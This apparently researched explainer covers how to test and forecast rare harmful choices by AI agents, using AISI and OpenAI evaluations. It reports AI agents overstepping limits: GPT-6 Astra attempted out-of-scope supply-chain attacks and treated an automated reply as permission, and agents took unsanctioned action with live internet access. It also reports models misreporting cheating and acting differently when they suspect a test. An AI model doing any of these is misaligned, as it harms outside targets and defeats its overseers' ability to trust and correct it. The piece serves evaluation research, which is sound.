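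The precision of these percentages depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Astra's true rate could then reasonably be anywhere from 18 to 43 percent, and Sol's from 2 to 17 percent. It would still be fairly safe to conclude that Astra attacks more often than Sol. But a model with a true rate of 6 percent could also make no attacks in 48 runs, so GPT-5.5's record of no attacks would not be enough to conclude that it is safer than Sol.

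The set-up also affected AISI's measurements. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In an office where a person answered such requests with a clear no, Astra's attack rate might be lower, but there is no reason to expect Sol's to change.

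Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives figures from the system card, OpenAI's report on its own and outside tests of the model. With no change to the model, the attack rate fell from 60 in 499 runs (12 percent) when the scope was unclear to 2 in 500 (0.4 percent) when the instructions prohibited using the internet.

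### Two tests that rank the models differently

OpenAI presents Astra as its best-behaved model so far, and supports this with a test it built after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond the authorised target. Its result was the opposite of AISI's.

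| Test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | Completing a supply chain attack out of scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

Both results can be correct, because the tests measure how the models tend to behave in different kinds of situations. The question of which model is "more likely to exceed its scope" has no answer until someone specifies the kind of situation. Developers can also train a model to avoid failures they already know about, so a test based on a past incident may be little help in predicting a failure that has not happened yet. AISI also based its test partly on earlier incidents, and it calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

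OpenAI also replies that the worrying results came largely from adversarial tests, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour. It reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. OpenAI simulated how the models would handle 54,218 internal tasks, and Socket reports at most 73 flags for either model, or about one in 740 tasks. For the company with the invoice agent, this rate is probably a better guide to an average day than AISI's 29.2 percent, but an average day is not the relevant case if someone sends the agent a fraudulent invoice meant to mislead it.

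A record also describes one particular version of a model. By December 2026 AISI was testing a successor to Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that Sol never broke into, but that both versions of Astra broke into in every completed run. An overseer who had used Sol's record to forecast what Astra could do on that network would have been wrong each time.

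### Choices too rare to show up in a test

A choice that an agent makes in 29 percent of runs soon shows up in testing. Suppose instead that the invoice agent sends money to a fraudster an average of once in 1,000 uses, or about 1,000 times in a million uses. It would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 test runs without doing so. A clean record over 3,000 runs is therefore only moderately strong evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

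If an event never occurs in n runs, its rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, by the usual 95 percent standard. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need three million runs without the event, which is impractical for long tasks. In AISI's test of the company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars, and three million would cost about half a billion.

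Warnings are also less reliable when bad choices are rare. Suppose a warning sign is 95 percent sensitive and 95 percent specific, meaning it appears before 95 percent of bad choices and is absent before 95 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 choices if bad ones occur at Astra's rate, at Sol's rate or at a rate of one in 1,000.

| How often the agent chooses badly | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
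|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2% | 27,740 | 3,540 | 89% |
| 6.3% | 5,985 | 4,685 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The sign is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, there are so many harmless choices that even 5 percent of them far outnumber the bad ones. For half of the alarms in that row to be correct, the sign could go off for only about one in 1,050 harmless choices.

The sign is still useful. An accountant who checks the 5,090 flagged invoices will catch 95 of the 100 bad payments without looking at the other 94,910. But an overseer who shut down the agent at every alarm would be wrong 98 percent of the time. A second sign can help if its mistakes are independent of the first sign's. Requiring both signs before raising an alarm would leave about 90 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 27 percent would be correct. If the same innocent features of an invoice set off both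 signs, the second adds much less.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

An overseer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the agent came to a bad choice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour the query's "elicitation probability". A model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times in a row and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Researchers can calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the network gives to each token in the sentence.

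Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these maximum values grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, their rule is roughly

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In other words, when the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor. The table gives an invented example in which it shrinks by a third each time. The first two rows come from testing and the last two are forecasts.

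| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about one in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about one in 60 |

A developer who collected one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, though, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

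The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century. To test it, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger sets, for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. Across all their settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were that close.

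A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 60 could mean anything from one in six to one in 600. But the errors tended to be on the safe side, with the method underestimating the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest ones. Its main weakness is that it assumes test queries and real ones come from the same source. If fraudsters invent a kind of email that the company never tested, the company's ten riskiest test emails may not reveal the danger.

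### Estimating probabilities that sampling cannot reach

Some researchers use the model's internal workings to estimate even smaller probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero for very rare events, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling instead oversamples inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. For example, suppose one email in a million contains a certain trick, and the agent falls for it 30 percent of the time. If the company builds a test set in which one email in ten contains the trick, the agent will fail on 3 percent of the set. The trick is 100,000 times as common there as in real life, so the company divides by 100,000 and gets a true rate of three in ten million.

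Another approach is to examine the scores the network gives to each possible next token. Even when the dangerous token never scores highest on any tested input, it comes closer on some inputs than on others. Researchers can fit a curve to these scores and estimate how often the token would get the highest score.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose one input in ten raises a score to the first level, one in ten of those raises it to the second, and so on. If the dangerous output lies at the sixth level, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A researcher can estimate each step from a modest number of samples, as long as they can generate new inputs that have already reached the previous level. The paper focuses on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a proper scoring rule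 for judging such estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate wastes investigators' time.

Both papers study whether a model's next token will be a particular one. The invoice agent makes its payment after hundreds of tokens of reasoning and several searches, and the total probability is spread over an enormous number of different routes. Extending the methods to choices like that will be much harder.

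### From the test to the world

Forecasts based on tests should eventually be compared with what agents do in real use. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation. Other models have already done something similar. In another AISI evaluation in 2026, agents with live internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The models involved included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

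OpenAI replies that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but gave no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed. The incident shows that unsanctioned attacks also happen outside simulations. It involved different models, instructions and targets, so it cannot confirm the 29.2 percent figure. A proper check would require forecasting a rate before release, then counting the same behaviour in the same kind of job afterwards. OpenAI's simulation of internal tasks is a step toward this, since the company can later compare the results with flags from real work.

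Test results are hard to carry over even to other tests. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had a language model write new scenarios from descriptions of existing tests, then measured how the models under test behaved in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour in the originals, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The exception was a set of tests for agents that act against their instructions or their owners' interests, where the correlation was 0.56.

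### Do models know what they would do?

Asking the agent what it would do takes much less computation than running it thousands of times. In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They found that the models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same behaviour could. They argued that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information that an observer of its behaviour lacks.

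Critics reply that models are good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but says this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. Someone who correctly guesses that their twin will order fish may just share the twin's tastes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed.

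A model asked to predict the result of its own reasoning might just report its first impression, which would be right whenever reasoning doesn't change its answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) therefore gives a model an ethical dilemma and asks, in separate prompts, for the probabilities it would give each action immediately and those it expects to give after reasoning step by step. The model has some knowledge of its own deliberation only if the second set of probabilities predicts the result of its reasoning better than the first.

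Blandfort and Pawar have run the most thorough comparison of forecasts. They used nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to users. In one set, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer in each subject. For each set, they then checked how well various forecasts matched the differences in behaviour between situations, such as exam subjects. The table shows the average correlations.

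| What the forecast relied on | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its view of "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its view of itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's view, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its view of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
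| Its view of AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models' predictions clearly reflected some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but were no better when the models predicted their own behavior. When given their own record, the models used it less well than an outside model did. Three of the most capable models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, predicted their own behavior no more accurately than smaller models did.

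Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, the models' estimates of their own rates averaged 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections in any subject. An overseer can therefore get a less biased answer by asking the agent what a typical AI agent would do.

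The 0.53 figure suggests that an overseer can forecast a new model's behaviour fairly well from that of existing models. This works when all models find the same situations difficult but fails when they differ, as they often do on tests of whether agents break the policies they have been given. On one of these tests, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with the target model's, and the target's own prediction reached only 0.11, even after it had seen the test questions. Prediction was difficult partly because the target saw only the start of each task and had to forecast a long interaction. But the invoice agent's job is of this kind, so the company can't put much trust in either method.

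Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour in the area it was trained on. It also changes how the model behaves, so the predictions partly describe the model as it was before training.

Models are also unreliable about their past choices. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports how often models tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests. By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it pursues its goal by doing something that the rules forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit it. An overseer should not rely on an agent's predictions of its own actions if the agent misreports what it has just done.

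### When the agent suspects a test

An agent can change its behaviour if it suspects that it is being tested or that a guard is present. AISI says the main limitation of its results on Astra is that Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated.

Let *s* be the probability that an agent suspects it is being tested, *a* its rate of bad choices when it does, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. An observer then sees bad choices at a rate of *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. The table compares two invented agents that suspect a test in 90 percent of test runs and 10 percent of real jobs.

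| Agent | Rate when it suspects a test | Rate when it doesn't | Rate seen in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well when it thinks someone is checking | 0% | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Treats a simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt | 30% | 0% | 27% | 3% |

Suspicion can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Astra's 29.2 percent could be too high or too low, and repeating the same test would make the figure more precise without correcting any such error.

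An overseer can look for suspicion in the reasoning trace. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI measures what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming becomes "oversight gaming" when the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. OpenAI says that it can count only the metagaming that a model writes down, and it concludes in its safety overview that its results show a need for methods that look beyond the chain of thought. It also warns in the system card that an absence of failures does not prove a model reliable.

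If the overseer can estimate how often the agent suspects a test, it can vary how realistic the test is and watch how the rate of bad choices changes. Suppose the first agent in the table suspects a test in 90 percent of runs when the test is crude and 50 percent when it is more realistic. It will choose badly in 3 percent of the crude runs and 15 percent of the realistic ones. If it suspects a test only 10 percent of the time in real use, extending the same line predicts bad choices in 27 percent of cases. This calculation goes wrong if the changes that make the test more realistic also make the bad choice easier or more tempting, or if the agent has suspicions that the overseer can't detect.

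Realistic tests are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The company with the invoice agent can make its test realistic more easily, because it has real invoices. It can let the agent handle them as they arrive while the accountant secretly holds every payment for approval. The agent sees exactly what it would see in normal use until it makes the payment call, so it should be no more suspicious than usual. The company would still learn nothing about frauds that nobody has tried yet, and it would have to keep the arrangement secret from an agent that may be able to read the accounts department's email.
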